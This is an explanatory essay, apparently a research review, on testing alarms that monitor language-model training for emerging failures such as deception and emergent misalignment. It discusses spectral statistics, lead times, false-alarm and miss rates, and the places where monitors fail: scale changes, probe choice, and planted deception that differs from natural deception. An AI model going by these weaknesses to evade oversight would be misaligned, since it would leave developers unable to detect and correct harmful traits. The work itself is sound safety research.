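Hennick and Corlouer call this table the two-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a similar object in quantum physics. It requires little computation, since the model only has to process the probe examples. The participation ratio (PR) of the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ describes how many patterns of movement are involved. The main alarm uses the variance of the same eigenvalues, which the researchers call the spectral heat capacity (SHC):

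$$\mathrm{SHC} = \frac1N\sum_i(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda)^2$$

Suppose the losses on 100 examples fluctuate independently, each with variance 1. All the eigenvalues are 1, so the SHC is 0 and the participation ratio is 100. If ten of those losses start to fluctuate identically, one eigenvalue rises to 10 and nine fall to 0. The SHC rises to 0.9 and the participation ratio falls to about 53, although the average loss may not have changed.

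These two numbers are closely related. Combining this formula with the one for the participation ratio gives

$$\mathrm{SHC} = \bar\lambda^2\left(\frac{N}{\mathrm{PR}}-1\right)$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is simply the average variance of a probe loss within the window. The SHC can therefore rise because the losses move together more or because they all fluctuate more. If a change in learning rate doubled the size of every fluctuation, the SHC would grow sixteenfold while the participation ratio stayed the same. The average variance of the losses is thus the trivial baseline that this monitor has to beat.

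There is a reason from physics to expect advance warning. If the loss has curvature $k$ along some direction, and each step with learning rate $\eta$ adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the position along that direction settles to a variance of about $\sigma^2/(2\eta k)$. As the curvature falls towards zero, the weights vary more along that direction, and all the losses that depend on it fluctuate together. But a run can also jump from one stable region to another without the first one flattening, in which case there may be no such warning.

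The method reportedly worked with little or no tuning in four settings: deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads (attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence) and emergent misalignment. In all four, the researchers already knew which transition to expect and could check the alarm against it. But a frontier developer who saw the SHC rise would not know whether the cause was a dangerous trait, a harmless skill or the learning-rate schedule.

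The result also depends on the probe examples, as Hennick and Corlouer stress. If a skill matters for one example in a thousand, a random set of 100 has only about a 0.5% chance of containing at least two such examples, the minimum for their losses to move together. Someone worried about deception has to include examples on which deception would change the loss, and choosing them requires some idea of what deception would look like. Slow drift also produces a dominant eigenvalue, even when the probe losses follow independent random walks, so the SHC also needs a matched random-walk baseline.

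*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a preprint, gives no lead times, false-alarm rates, calibration or comparison with baselines. Its four successes therefore show that the signal exists around known transitions, but its value as an alarm is still unknown.

### Testing an alarm as a forecast

Howe's experiments show what such a test can look like. The event was the start of induction in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Induction relies on an attention head that forms earlier and attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as the alarm. Thirty networks had identical settings and different random seeds. Ten others trained on data with no repetition, which made induction useless, and five more had only one layer, which makes induction impossible.

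In the 30 networks that learned induction, the alarm's timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the event's, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps early. The best possible loss threshold had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. The two monitors would look equally good by correlation, but only the alarm gives useful notice.

The alarm never went off in the ten networks trained without repetition. Howe then designed a second language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself, and there the alarm went off in all ten networks that couldn't learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's output, raised no false alarms in that language. Across all 33 blocked networks in the study, the appropriate rule raised none. This is encouraging, but with 33 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

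Before training new networks, Howe also predicted that induction would start between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This held for all ten wider networks and for nine of ten trained on a new language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, so the delay was not a fixed number of steps. A proportional rule, which placed the start of induction at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, then held for all five networks trained at a new learning rate.

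In grokking networks, Howe found a tradeoff between controlling false alarms and robustness. The monitor that best controlled false alarms on ordinary runs lost all its lead time when an intervention held the weight norm fixed. It had learned to use the norm as context, which the intervention removed. A developer who changes the training recipe between the pilot runs and the frontier run could cause the same failure.

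### Planting the failure a safety monitor should catch

A test for a safety monitor has to start with a definition of the failure that is more specific than "deception." A usable definition might be that the model gives false accounts of its own actions in at least 5% of a fixed set of conversations, at two successive checkpoints. Howe twice had to abandon definitions based on a fraction of a run's own maximum, because a single late outlier could change when the event was judged to have happened.

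The next step is to cause this failure deliberately and compare the monitor with alternatives that need little compute. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) does this for a model with 0.6 billion weights, using duplicated data, an excessive learning rate and a shift to different data. A monitor based on the effective rank of the hidden states detected all three within 60 steps. But duplicated data made the rank rise, so the conventional alarm, which triggers when rank falls, did not go off. Tracking the loss on held-out text usually revealed the problem at least as quickly, and the rank monitor was never more than ten steps ahead. The rank monitor also raised false alarms on two or all of the three healthy runs, depending on the setting.

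A monitor needs to be tested at more than one model size, because its miss rate may change with size. If it missed 2% of planted failures at 1 billion weights, 5% at 8 billion and 12% at 70 billion, the average of 6% would be a poor estimate for a larger model. The most informative test is to predict the result at a held-out size before training a model of that size, as Wortsman and colleagues did.

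The experiment also needs runs in which the model becomes more capable without developing the failure. Otherwise, a monitor that only tracks ordinary progress would score well. Early checkpoints from emergent misalignment experiments provide some examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. An alarm at those early checkpoints is probably responding to the model learning the task.

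Researchers should fix thresholds before the test runs begin. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, compressed many training metrics into a few numbers and found that these drifted before training collapsed. They describe the result as retrospective, and it relies on a window that ends at the collapse, which nobody can locate during a live run. Thresholds can also fail because healthy models differ. Huang and colleagues found that the average similarity between a router's weight vectors was about 0 in one working model and 0.5 in another, although both routers spread their choices equally widely.

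Finally, an evaluation should count misses and false alarms per run, not per checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, training the K2 Team's largest model would produce 1,800 checkpoints. If the whole run were safe, a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of safe checkpoints would raise 36 false alarms. Counting per run can also make a monitor look better. Nghiem and colleagues report that all five false alarms from their trait monitor came from runs that later became dangerous, so it raised none in the 12 runs that stayed safe. Still, zero in 12 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 22%, and showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without an error.

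The most serious objection to this procedure is that a planted failure may differ from one that arises naturally. Planted numerical faults resemble natural ones well, because coarse rounding produces the same kind of error as the real problem. The resemblance is much less certain for deception. Fine-tuning a model to deceive may change its weights and hidden states differently from deception that develops gradually because it is rewarded. There is little reason to trust a monitor that misses the planted version, and one that catches it may still miss natural deception, which is harder to detect. Planting the same failure in several ways, and keeping one of them out of the calibration data, would at least show how much the method of planting matters.

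### Two alarms that miss the same failures

Developers might hope to make up for imperfect monitors by running several. Suppose each of two monitors misses a fraction $p$ of failures, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. The chance that both miss the same failure is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two monitors each miss $p = 10\%$ of failures and their misses are independent, 1% of failures get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.8, the share that gets past both is $0.01 + 0.8\times0.09 = 8.2\%$, so the second monitor catches 1.8 more failures in every hundred.

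The correlation between two metrics' readings can differ from the correlation between their misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of failing runs, and their readings on those runs follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the share of failing runs that both miss is about 6.9%. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 3.2%. The effective number of metrics doesn't give this joint miss rate either, but it can be estimated directly by counting the planted failures that both monitors miss. With 50 planted failures and the same 10% miss rates, the number missed by both would average 0.5 if the misses were independent and about four if they correlated at 0.8.

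Adding a second monitor can also do more harm than good. The monitors' false alarms may be independent even when their misses have a common cause. If each monitor has an independent 5% false-alarm rate and either one can stop the run, the combined rate is 9.75%. In the example above, the developer would have nearly doubled the false alarms to reduce misses from 10% to 8.2%.

Monitors that use different evidence are more likely to miss different failures. For example, if one monitor reads hidden states on neutral questions, adding one that uses adversarial questions or examines weight updates probably helps more than adding a second monitor of the same kind.

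Metrics that agree once a failure is obvious can also start reacting at different times. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) deliberately distorted reinforcement learning and tracked the gap between the probabilities that the training and text-generation programs assign to the same tokens. This gap grew noticeably while gradient norm and entropy still looked normal. All three were abnormal by the time training collapsed.

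### What each result supports

| Test result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A metric follows the failure in a small model's logs | The two move together under that training recipe |
| At the same false-alarm rate, it misses fewer failures than loss, weight norm or step number | The metric is worth computing for that model |
| With fixed thresholds, it catches planted failures in new runs | The alarm has a measured miss rate for that failure at that size |
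| It stays silent when models gain the capability without the failure | The alarm responds to more than general progress |
| A prediction made in advance holds for a larger model | Using it one size further up is reasonable if the recipe is similar |
| A frontier run ends without an alarm | The tested kind of failure has become less likely |

The strength of the last claim depends on the monitor's miss rate at frontier scale. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a failure at 5% before the run, and the monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the monitor misses 10% of failures, a run without an alarm lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it misses 50%, the chance falls only to 2.7%. If it misses every such failure, as the trait monitor did when Nghiem and colleagues moved it to a larger Qwen model, the absence of an alarm provides no reassurance.
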